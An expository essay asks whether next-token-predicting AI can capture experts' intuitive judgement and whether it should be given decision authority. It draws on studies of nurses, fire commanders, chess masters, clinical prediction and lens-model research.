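# Can token-predicting AI capture human judgement, and what follows for giving it authority?

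## The claim and the terms it uses

Intuitive judgement is a verdict a person reaches by recognising a situation as a whole, without working through steps they could state. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their abilities by training to predict the next symbol in sequences, most of them text. Several writers conclude that such systems cannot have intuitive judgement, and that people should therefore keep the decisions that depend on it.

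Hospital wards offer a clear example of the judgement at issue. Ominyi, Eze and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Evidence‐Based Practice in Critical Care Nursing*, spent eight months of 2022 studying critical care units at two hospitals in the English Midlands, through 56 observation sessions and interviews with 36 staff. In one session an advanced clinical practitioner, a senior clinician with wide powers to decide on treatment, noticed that a patient recovering from surgery looked unusually drowsy and pale. The patient's early warning score was normal. (This score adds up points for readings like pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and staff are meant to call for help when the total is high.) The practitioner intervened anyway, acting on what the observers recorded as a gut feeling. Ominyi and colleagues write that this prevented the patient from getting worse, though a single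 case cannot show what would have happened otherwise. A nurse at the same hospital told them: "Sometimes, you just know when something isn't right, even before the vitals change." She then named part of what she went by, a look in the eyes and a change in the breathing.

The argument from cases like this one to a limit on machine authority has five steps:

1. Much human judgement is non-verbal and holistic: the person takes in the whole situation and cannot say how the verdict came about.
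2. Token predictors (systems trained to predict the next symbol) learn only from what someone has put into symbols.
3. So token predictors cannot capture such judgement.
4. Authority over a decision should go only to something that captures the judgement the decision calls for.
5. So people should withhold that authority from token predictors.

A critic can reject any one of these steps without rejecting the others. Experts may be wrong about how holistic their judgement is, since a person who cannot describe a method may still be following a simple one. The premise about symbols may be weaker when the data comes from cameras and sensors as well as writers. "Cannot capture" does not follow if wordless skill leaves a pattern in what people write and do, because a learner might pick up the pattern without anyone stating it. As for the principle about authority, hospitals already call an emergency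 team when a few readings pass a threshold, although nobody thinks the threshold captures a nurse's judgement. Even a perfect copy of a good judge might be the wrong thing to put in charge, for instance if no one could answer for its mistakes. Proving whether machines can capture intuitive judgement would therefore not by itself settle whether they should make decisions.

Andrew Likierman, a professor at London Business School and its former dean, defends a version of the argument. In the school's *Good news for humans* he writes that "whatever a machine does through AI, it does not exercise judgement". He defines judgement as a combination of relevant knowledge and experience with personal qualities. According to the school's *Why human judgement is essential in the age of AI*, his book *Judgement at Work* divides it into six elements: relevant knowledge, awareness of context, trust, feelings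 and beliefs, choice, and delivery. He holds that machines are "not good at identifying relevance through context", and that exercising judgement includes "knowing who and what to trust". He accepts that machines are faster and more consistent, and that they do better than people in some medical specialties, such as radiology.

Some examples in this debate concern private information, meaning what the human decider knows about a case and the model has not received, rather than wordless skill. In *AI may transform business, but human judgment still guides decisions*, Effron describes a board that asked what to offer for another company. An AI model suggested a price that seemed low to Effron, who was advising on the deal, because the two chief executives had a fraught relationship. The seller refused that price and later accepted a higher one. Effron credits judgement with the difference,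 perhaps rightly, but he can state what he knew in one sentence, and he does not say whether anyone gave the model that information. *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI* (Turekian, Gabel and Martin, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a student uses generative AI to recommend a vaccination strategy and misses the unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust. All three facts would fit in a short prompt, but knowing to ask about them is harder and may well be intuitive.

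### Tacit knowledge and non-linear judgement

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Smith, 2003, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). *Prerequisites for entry to advanced nurse practitioner studies* reports interviews with Norwegian students of nurse anaesthesia, all of whom used the term. They connected it with spotting a patient's decline without relying on the equipment, and said that this knowledge took years of seeing very ill patients to develop.

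Non-linear judgement is a separate idea, though people often confuse the two. A cue is a piece of information used to make a judgement, such as a symptom or a test result. In a linear judgement, each cue adds a fixed amount, whatever the other cues are. An early warning score is linear in this sense. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a heart rate between 111 and 129 beats a minute adds two points, whether or not the patient has a fever. In a non-linear judgement, which psychologists also call configural, the weight of one cue depends on the values of others.

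Suppose a nurse attends to two cues: whether a restless patient has gone quiet, and whether the patient's breathing is laboured. If the breathing is easy, quiet is good news, since the patient has probably settled. If the breathing is laboured, quiet is bad news, since the patient may be too exhausted to struggle. Put invented numbers on the danger: 2 for restless with easy breathing, 1 for quiet with easy breathing, 5 for restless with laboured breathing, 9 for quiet with laboured breathing. Going quiet lowers the danger by 1 in one case and raises it by 4 in the other. No sum of separate points can do that, because a sum has to give "quiet" the same value every time. Write q = 1 for quiet, l = 1 for laboured, and 0 otherwise, and the numbers fit

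$$\text{danger} = 2 - q + 3l + 5ql$$

where the last term, the product of the two cues, does the work.

An ordinary sum can sometimes combine two cues that need to be read together. For example, a blood oxygen level of 95% is less reassuring if staff had to keep turning up the oxygen supply to hold it there. A score can account for this by adding points for a low level and more points for extra oxygen.

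The formula with the product term is non-linear but not tacit, because it is written down for anyone to read. A nurse might also judge by a simple sum that she cannot report, and her judgement would then be tacit but linear. So experts' inability to explain their judgement is not evidence that it has a complicated form.

### What next-token prediction is

A token is one item from a fixed list of symbols. Software converts text, images, sound or movements into tokens for a model to process. For text, the list typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of items, mostly words and pieces of words, so "unwell" might become "un" and "well". The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens and estimates how likely each item on the list is to come next. To write text, the software picks a token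 according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Training begins with text that already exists. At each position the network assigns a probability p to the token that actually came next, and the penalty is −log p. Say a nurse's note reads "patient pale and" and the next word was "drowsy". If the network gave "drowsy" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9 (using natural logarithms); if it gave 0.4, about 0.9. Training changes the weights, a little at a time, so as to bring down the average over all N tokens in the data:

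$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". The average is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often writers continue in each way. The formula doesn't refer to rules, reasons or definitions. If the last word of a note is the nurse's verdict, the network lowers its penalty by predicting that word from the preceding text, using any arithmetic that works, whether or not the nurse could have explained her verdict. The network can learn about what she saw but didn't write down only so far as it shows indirectly in what she did write.

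"Predicting the next token" describes a model's input, its output and how training scores that output. It doesn't specify the computation in between, which is highly non-linear. Each layer of the network combines its inputs, then passes the result through a function that bends it or cuts it off. Without those functions, all the layers together would compute only a single weighted sum. Most current language models also use attention, a step in which one token's influence on the result depends on which other tokens are present. Such a network can easily represent the reversal in the example of the quiet patient, but whether training finds the right reversals is an empirical question.

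Current systems also learn from more than predicting existing text. Developers train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring sequences more likely. This rewards output for succeeding or pleasing the rater rather than for matching what somebody wrote. Many systems also train on images, and some, in robotics, on recorded movements.

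### Capture, and the difference between codifying and encoding

"Capture" has two senses here. Behavioural capture means reproducing the verdicts a person would give, including on new cases, so a list of remembered answers does not qualify. Mechanistic capture means reaching those verdicts by the same kind of process as the person. Much of what proponents say concerns process. Likierman's reasons include that machines lack consciousness, emotion and conscience. An article in Scientific American argues that a language model cannot do what judgement is for, because it cannot form beliefs or check its output against the world. If these points are right, they are evidence against mechanistic capture, but they do not show whether a system would flag the same patients as an experienced nurse. People can find that out only by comparing the two. Behavioural capture also does not guarantee correctness,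 because a faithful copy of the nurse would repeat her mistakes.

The premise about symbols is ambiguous in a similar way. To codify knowledge is to state it as rules that someone without the skill could follow. To encode something is to represent it as data, whether or not anyone can state the rule behind it. A photograph of a pale face, for example, encodes the pallor without stating any rule. If "put into symbols" means codified, the premise is false of systems that learn from photographs, and doubtful even of systems that learn from ordinary prose, most of which does not consist of rules. If it means encoded, the premise is true, but the argument then also depends on the claim that wordless judgement leaves too little trace in the data for a model to learn from.

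Researchers have tried both with nurses' worry. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, partly codified it. They gathered 170 descriptions of what made nurses worry from 18 studies and reduced them to 37 signs under ten headings, such as changes in breathing, agitation and new pain. The tenth heading, "knowing without a rationale", includes "gut feeling" and knowing that something is wrong, so it covers worry that the other nine don't explain. Seven of the studies reported worry before the vital signs worsened. However, most of the evidence was retrospective, and people tend to remember the worries that came true.

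Wan and colleagues inferred nurses' concern from how often they checked on patients. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient check more often, and the electronic record stores the time of each check. Using intensive care records from 208 American hospitals, the researchers counted the checks and tried to predict, twelve hours ahead, which patients would die or suffer cardiac arrest. They scored each method by its F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that were right. An early warning score alone reached 0.16, the counts alone 0.19, and the two together 0.25. These scores are low. The combined model found 28% of the cases, and about three in four of its alarms were false. The comparison also favours the counts somewhat, since the early warning score used a fixed threshold while the other two models were fitted to the data. And staff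 may check a very sick patient often because of orders or routine rather than intuition. Still, the counts added information that the early warning score lacked, without nurses having to say what worried them.

The predictor here was a simple statistical formula, not a token predictor. It used traces of the nurses' judgement as input but did not capture that judgement in either sense, and without a nurse at the bedside it would have had nothing to count. Sarah Rossetti, who led the development of a related hospital system called CONCERN, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that CONCERN would not work without the decisions and expert opinions that nurses feed into it.

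### Advice and delegation

Delegation means giving another party the power to decide or act, as distinct from asking its advice. The CONCERN early warning system gives advice, in the form of a score shown as a green, yellow or red icon on the list of patients. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to see the score or to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. Patients in the units that saw the score had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in hospital and a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The hospitals' rules on when to escalate care were the same in both groups, and nurses and doctors made every decision. The trial is strong evidence that the advice helped, but it did not test letting the software order transfers itself.

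Hospitals already make this distinction among people. Douw and colleagues describe emergency response systems in which a nurse's worry is enough to call the team, others in which it counts only alongside worsening vital signs, and others that leave it out. A nurse's authority to act on the same worry therefore depends on where she works. At the second hospital Ominyi and colleagues studied, an experienced nurse remembered an earlier patient with a difficult airway and recognised the early signs of an obstruction. She asked a registrar, a doctor in specialist training, before changing the treatment, because the hospital's protocol left that decision to the doctor.

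## How experts judge by recognition, and how little of it they can report

The argument against giving token predictors authority begins with the claim that much human judgement is non-verbal and holistic. Nurses' accounts of gut feelings fit that claim but don't show how the feelings arise. Psychologists have tried to find out by questioning experts about real emergencies and testing them in laboratories.

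### Decisions on the fireground

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters to learn how people decide when the stakes are high. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first fire chief he interviewed told him "I don't make decisions" and said he just followed protocol.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers who averaged 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 incidents, most of them fires. The interviewers went back over these incidents and found 156 points where the commander could have acted differently. The officers estimated that 132 of these decisions took less than a minute.

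Decision theorists often describe choosing as a comparison: list the options, score each one on everything that matters, and take the highest total. Klein and colleagues found signs of officers comparing options at fewer than 12% of the decision points, and even those officers weighed only a few things, such as time and risk. At 127 of the 156 points, the commander recognised the situation as an example of something familiar and did what usually works there. Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. It goes like this:

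1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the place where flames show and the materials of the building.
2. The cues match a type of situation that the commander knows from experience.
3. The match brings a typical action to mind. It also brings expectations about what should happen next, a sense of which goals are realistic, and a sense of which cues to watch, as Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, summarises the model.
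4. If there is time, or if something doesn't fit, the commander imagines carrying out the action. If it works in imagination, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, or drops it and tries the next action that comes to mind.

In one rescue, the commander went through all of these steps. A semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was hanging face down on the metal supports of a sign, where two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first considered the standard harness, which fastens at the front. He imagined moving her into position for it and realised this would endanger her and his crew, while fastening it from behind would strain her back. He then considered a rescue strap, but it had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves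 to a ladder. It was easy to attach from behind, so he sent for one. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

The belt was too big, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler. Recognition had quickly given him a workable option, but not necessarily the best one. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, told firefighters that the model can help explain bad decisions as well as good ones.

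This commander could recount each option he had imagined and why he dropped it. The wordless part of his judgement came earlier, when the harness came to mind as the right tool for that kind of rescue.

In another incident, an officer relied almost entirely on recognition he couldn't put into words. He led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred instead that he had reacted to a mismatch, because the combination of heat, noise and the water's effect didn't fit the kind of fire he thought he was fighting. If they are right, he had noticed all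 the cues and could describe them later, but couldn't say that they had led him to order the crew out.

Firefighters have stated rules, but applying them requires recognizing situations that the rules don't describe. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" helps only someone who can tell when a roof is about to collapse. At a plastics factory, firefighters reported that part of the roof felt spongy, and the commander went up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people. He agreed with them and got everyone off the roof. Klein and colleagues write that nobody can describe the feeling, and that people learn it by walking on solid roofs and spongy ones. They also looked for rules that a novice could safely follow regardless of context, and found none in the incidents they studied.

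The study has some serious gaps as evidence. Klein and colleagues asked how commanders decided but didn't assess whether they decided well. They had no formal check that two people would classify the decisions in the same way. They sometimes had to suggest the alternative options themselves, because the officers couldn't think of any. In the study's favour, the interviewers pressed first for signs of rules and deliberate comparison, and looked for another description only when they couldn't get any. Still, the evidence came from officers' memories, in a few cases of incidents more than five years old, so an officer who said he considered only one option may have forgotten another.

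### What chess masters see

Chess lets researchers study recognition without relying on what players say about their own thinking. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters search through no more moves than weaker players do, but think of better ones to begin with. He also found that a master could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with one master, one good amateur and one beginner. They used positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After five seconds' viewing, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon also tested the players on boards with the pieces placed at random. On these boards the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had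 done on real positions. The master's advantage evidently came from remembering the sort of arrangements that chess games produce, not from a better memory in general.

Chase and Simon explained this with "chunks", groups of pieces that a player has seen so often that memory stores each group as a single unit. On their account, a person can hold only about five items in mind at once, but if each item is a familiar group of four or five pieces, the person can remember 20 pieces or more.

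Chase and Simon timed the gaps between piece placements to find where one chunk ended and the next began. In one task, players copied a position that remained in view. The pieces a player put down after a single glance were seldom more than two seconds apart, and longer gaps tended to come when he looked back at the original. The gaps looked similar when players rebuilt a position from memory, so Chase and Simon took a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks.

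Textbooks repeated the result about random boards for years, but it was slightly wrong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest players remembered more than the weakest in every experiment except the one Simon had published with Chase. The advantage is small. An extra 400 points on Elo, the chess rating scale, goes with about one more piece remembered on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one. Few of the experiments had enough players to detect such a small difference reliably.

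This small correction affects whether "holistic" is the right word. A random board has no overall shape or plan, so a player who perceived positions only as wholes should lose all of the advantage there, while one who knows many small groups should keep a little of it, because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found the same pattern beyond chess. In 49 of 55 comparisons, experts recalled scrambled material from their field, such as musical notes in random order or shuffled lines of a computer program, better than novices did. Where the studies gave enough detail, the correlation between expertise and recall averaged 0.41 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). It fell to 0.29 when Sala and Gobet adjusted for weak results that had probably gone unpublished.

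So an expert may feel that she takes in a situation whole when she is recognising many familiar parts of it. This doesn't rule out larger patterns, since most of the master's advantage vanishes on a random board, and Sala and Gobet conclude only that small structures explain part of expert memory. Remembering a position is also different from judging it. Still, the experiments undermine any inference that a judgement has no parts because it came all at once.

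### What people can report

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for their reasons, people infer a plausible cause and give it as the explanation, without realising that they inferred it.

A lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare describes one of the experiments behind this claim. Passers-by judged the quality of several garments set out in a row, and they strongly favoured the one furthest to the right, although the researchers had randomised the order. Nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

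People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had done so by choice moved towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had believed a week before, they reported their new opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the reasons for their judgements accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and seems a plausible cause. Even then, in their view, the person has guessed correctly rather than observed the process. Most of their evidence came from experiments on attitudes, fears and preferences, not experts at work, so it doesn't show how much a fire officer or a nurse can report.

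Critics have replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of one related study showed people did have some access to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead to how researchers have interpreted Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with stockings. On this view, people can be wrong about what caused a decision and still be right about how they experienced making it. The passers-by were mistaken about what influenced them, but they may have been right about what went through their minds.

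That seems a fair defence of introspection, but it does not help much with capturing an expert's judgement. Anyone who wants to teach or copy a nurse's judgement needs to know which signs cause her verdict. She could describe her thoughts faithfully and still be wrong about which signs those were. Delay makes such reports less reliable. Psychologists who checked the accounts people give after finishing a task found a good deal of forgetting and invention, which is another reason for caution about the fireground interviews.

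Experts can sometimes report much more than they first think, though, if they are asked the right questions. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how, but when researchers asked them about particular cases in detail, they described a range of cues, some of them not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people report whatever seems a plausible cause, a general question would miss cues like these. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course for newcomers.

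So experts can report some "inexpressible" knowledge if they are asked about it in the right way. But a list of cues isn't the whole skill, because a new nurse still has to learn to see them, much as a firefighter has to learn the feel of a roof. The reasons experts write down unprompted are also an unreliable guide to how they reached their conclusions, so a model trained on those reasons would learn people's theories about their own judgement, some of which are false.

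### When a feeling of knowing deserves trust

None of this shows whether intuitive judgements are any good. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors people make when they rely on intuition, while Klein documented the successes of experts who relied on it. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A nurse recognises that a baby is ill much as a small child recognises a dog, and neither can explain how.

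If intuition is recognition, it requires patterns to recognise and a way to learn them. Kahneman and Klein therefore set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain identifiable cues that have a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those relations through long practice with quick, clear feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions like these.

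A regular environment can still contain a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable and skilled players win over time. The amount of practice needed also varies. By one estimate, a chess master puts in 10,000 hours and learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, while children learn to tell dogs from cats with far less practice.

Some professions fail because there is too little in their environment to learn. Kahneman and Klein put stock picking in this group, because if public information predicted a share's future price, buyers would already have pushed the price to match. They also include long-term political forecasting. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts of political and economic events for years and found them no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

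Other professions get poor feedback. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may learn quickly whether their short-term judgements were right, but evidence of their long-term failures is delayed, rare and ambiguous. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

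In 1992, James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many occupations. He found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

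Applying these conditions risks circular reasoning. Kahneman and Klein concluded, largely from the failure of Tetlock's experts, that long-term political events are unpredictable. If experts' success is the only test of whether an environment is regular, regularity can't explain that success. Experts may also fail where useful cues exist but are faint, and Kahneman and Klein accept that a statistical formula can sometimes find weak regularities that people miss. The neonatal nurses are a better case, because a blood test provided an independent check on their judgement of each baby.

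People cannot tell whether their intuition is sound by how sure they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed and tested candidates for officer training. Each time, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could predict how well he would do. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he kept feeling the same way. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well pieces of information agree, whatever their quality, so several weak facts that point the same way can leave a person very sure.

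Some experts do know their limits. Weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their field, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Some physicians are especially good at noticing when a case fits no familiar category. But a physician can notice this without noticing that their own hunch has no basis, and Kahneman and Klein found no inner sign that separates skilled intuitions from unskilled ones.

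A nurse's worry about a patient falls somewhere in between. A patient's decline often has early signs, and a nurse who waits will usually soon learn whether she was right. But if she acts on her worry and the patient stays well, as with the drowsy patient in the English Midlands, she never finds out. Over the years, such cases could make her more confident without making her more accurate.

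## Whether expert judgement is non-linear: modelling the judge with an equation

If experts judge a case as a whole, the weight they give to one cue should depend on the others, and a formula that only adds up points should predict their verdicts poorly. Psychologists have tested this for decades by fitting such formulas to experts' decisions. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces this approach to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who suggested using linear equations to work out what goes on in a corn judge's mind.

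Researchers call the method policy capturing. They collect a set of cases, such as patients or job applicants, and describe each one with the same numerical cues. An expert looks at the cues and gives each case a numerical verdict. Regression, a standard statistical procedure, then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the expert's verdicts. The resulting equation is a model of the judge. Researchers can build it without knowing how the cases turned out, because they fit the weights only to the expert's verdicts. Replacing the expert with the equation is called bootstrapping.

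### The lens model equation

An expert may know something about how the cues combine that a model misses by just adding them up. But experts are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, points out that boredom, tiredness and illness lead clinicians to give different verdicts on identical cases, while an equation always gives the same one.

The lens model equation, which comes from work on a theory by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows how these two effects add up. It requires two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the expert's verdicts and one to predict the true outcomes. Each verdict then consists of a linear prediction plus a remainder, and so does each outcome. Regression leaves the remainders uncorrelated with the cues, so verdicts can agree with outcomes in only two ways: the predictions agree, or the remainders agree. The expert's accuracy is the sum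 of the two:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

All the terms are correlations:

- $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between verdicts and outcomes.
- $R_e$ is how well a linear equation predicts the outcomes from the cues. The e stands for environment.
- $R_s$ is how well a linear equation predicts the expert's verdicts from the cues. The s stands for subject.
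- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high if the expert weights the cues in roughly the right way.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two remainders. If the expert knows about a combination of cues that matters and that a sum misses, C is above zero.

The model of the judge keeps the expert's weights and drops the remainder, so its accuracy is simply $G R_e$.

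Suppose that $R_e$ and $R_s$ are both 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.1. The first part of the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, and the second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, for a total of 0.612. The linear model of the expert scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The expert has some valid non-linear knowledge, but it makes up for only a quarter of the 0.144 lost by departing from the linear rule. This expert would need a C above 0.4 to do better than the model.

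### Psychologists and the equations fitted to them

Goldberg used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who had to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using eleven scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Each psychologist rated the same 861 patients, whom hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered much more than the separate scores, so the task should have favoured non-linear judgement.

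The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 psychologists, 25 were less accurate than their own models, though never by more than 0.07. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and C 0.08. By the equation, whatever the psychologists knew beyond the linear rule raised their accuracy by about 0.05, and departing from the rule lowered it by about 0.07. They would have needed a C of about 0.13 to be as accurate as their models.

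Goldberg then averaged the 29 ratings of each patient. These averages did slightly better than the linear model of them (0.35 against 0.33), and their C was 0.13. Averaging cancels much of the inconsistency of individual judges, so this suggests that the linear models left out some real knowledge, which individual psychologists applied too inconsistently to benefit from. But the difference is tiny, and the model did better in three of the seven groups of patients.

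No individual psychologist scored above 0.39, but a formula that added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. Such formulas, which are based on the actual outcomes of past cases, have a longer track record than models of the judge, which are based on the judge's verdicts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recall that Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons in 1954 and that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, counting as a draw one study that he had wrongly scored for the clinicians. In their own review of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64.

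In most of these studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, which makes the result more striking. However, Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases but the formula could not. That made the comparison fair, but it also left untested some experts' ability to recognise cases they shouldn't judge.

### Results from other tasks

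*Determinants of linear judgment*, a 2007 working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, combined five decades of lens model studies. It covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, where an environment is one set of cues and outcomes that a group of people judged. The version published under the same title in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers. In the working paper, people's accuracy averaged 0.55 and their models' accuracy 0.64. G averaged 0.81, $R_e$ 0.79, $R_s$ 0.80 and C only 0.05.

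The low average for C is weak evidence about experts. About four in five of the environments came from laboratory experiments, and most had only two or three cues. Many of the experimental papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted the missing values as zero because of how the experimenters had generated the data. In the 27 environments with expert judges, C averaged 0.17, and the models outperformed the experts by only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that expertise may let people use non-linear knowledge that a linear model can't capture. The experts were still no more accurate than the novices overall, but their tasks were harder to predict.

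*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analysed 35 studies of tasks that resemble real decisions, excluding any in which the judges received feedback or had a chance to learn. It also found that the models were more accurate than the people, but it found no clear evidence that the models' advantage depended on whether the judges were experts. Of the 39 tasks it lists from medicine, business, education and psychology, the model did better in 28 and the people in ten, with one tie. The model's median advantage was only 0.04.

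The exceptions include clinicians and students who estimated people's IQ from an inkblot test and did better than their models by 0.14 to 0.19. But they judged only 30 people, which is very few for fitting an equation with ten cues. Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for flaws such as measurement error, which *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* says earlier reviews had failed to do properly. The correction increased the models' estimated advantage.

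Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested whether these equations work because they extract an expert's knowledge and leave out the mistakes. For each task, they built 10,000 equations with random weights, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction, so that a higher test score, for example, always improved a student's prospects. They then compared the average accuracy of these random equations with that of the judges, the models of the judges and an equation that weighted every cue equally.

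| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The random equations did about as well as the models of the judges or better, and equal weights did best in every row. The exact weights matter little if the cues are sensible and their weights have the right sign. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8 even when X and Y are uncorrelated. So a model may be more accurate than an expert because it adds up the right cues consistently, and it may capture little that is particular to that expert. How well a model captures a judge is therefore a separate question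 from how accurate it is. In the lens model equation, $R_s$ measures how closely a linear model reproduces the judge's verdicts.

### Why a good linear fit doesn't show that judgement is linear

Goldberg, summing up ten years of research, reports that for many clinical decisions a simple linear equation predicts a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's own consistency allows. This doesn't rule out non-linear judgement. Paul Hoffman, one of the psychologists who introduced these models, called them "paramorphic". Dawes explains this to mean that a weighted average can simulate a person's judgements even though the person's mind doesn't compute one.

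The invented nurse from the first section, who took quiet as a good sign with easy breathing and a bad sign with laboured breathing, shows how easily this happens. If her four kinds of patient are equally common, the linear equation that best fits her danger ratings (2, 1, 5 and 9) is

$$\text{danger} = 0.75 + 1.5q + 5.5l$$

where q is 1 for a quiet patient and l is 1 for laboured breathing. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.92 with her ratings, which most researchers would consider an excellent fit. Yet the equation treats quiet as a bad sign in every patient, so it is wrong about what quiet means in half of them.

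Comparing the nurse's accuracy with her model's would expose the problem. If her ratings are exactly right, C is 1, because wherever the model mispredicts her ratings, it is wrong about the patients by the same amount. She then scores 1 and her model 0.92. So a high $R_s$ can hide non-linear judgement, but the lens model equation still captures that judgement when it is valid. Goldberg's psychologists did show some valid non-linear judgement, but too little to make up for their inconsistency.

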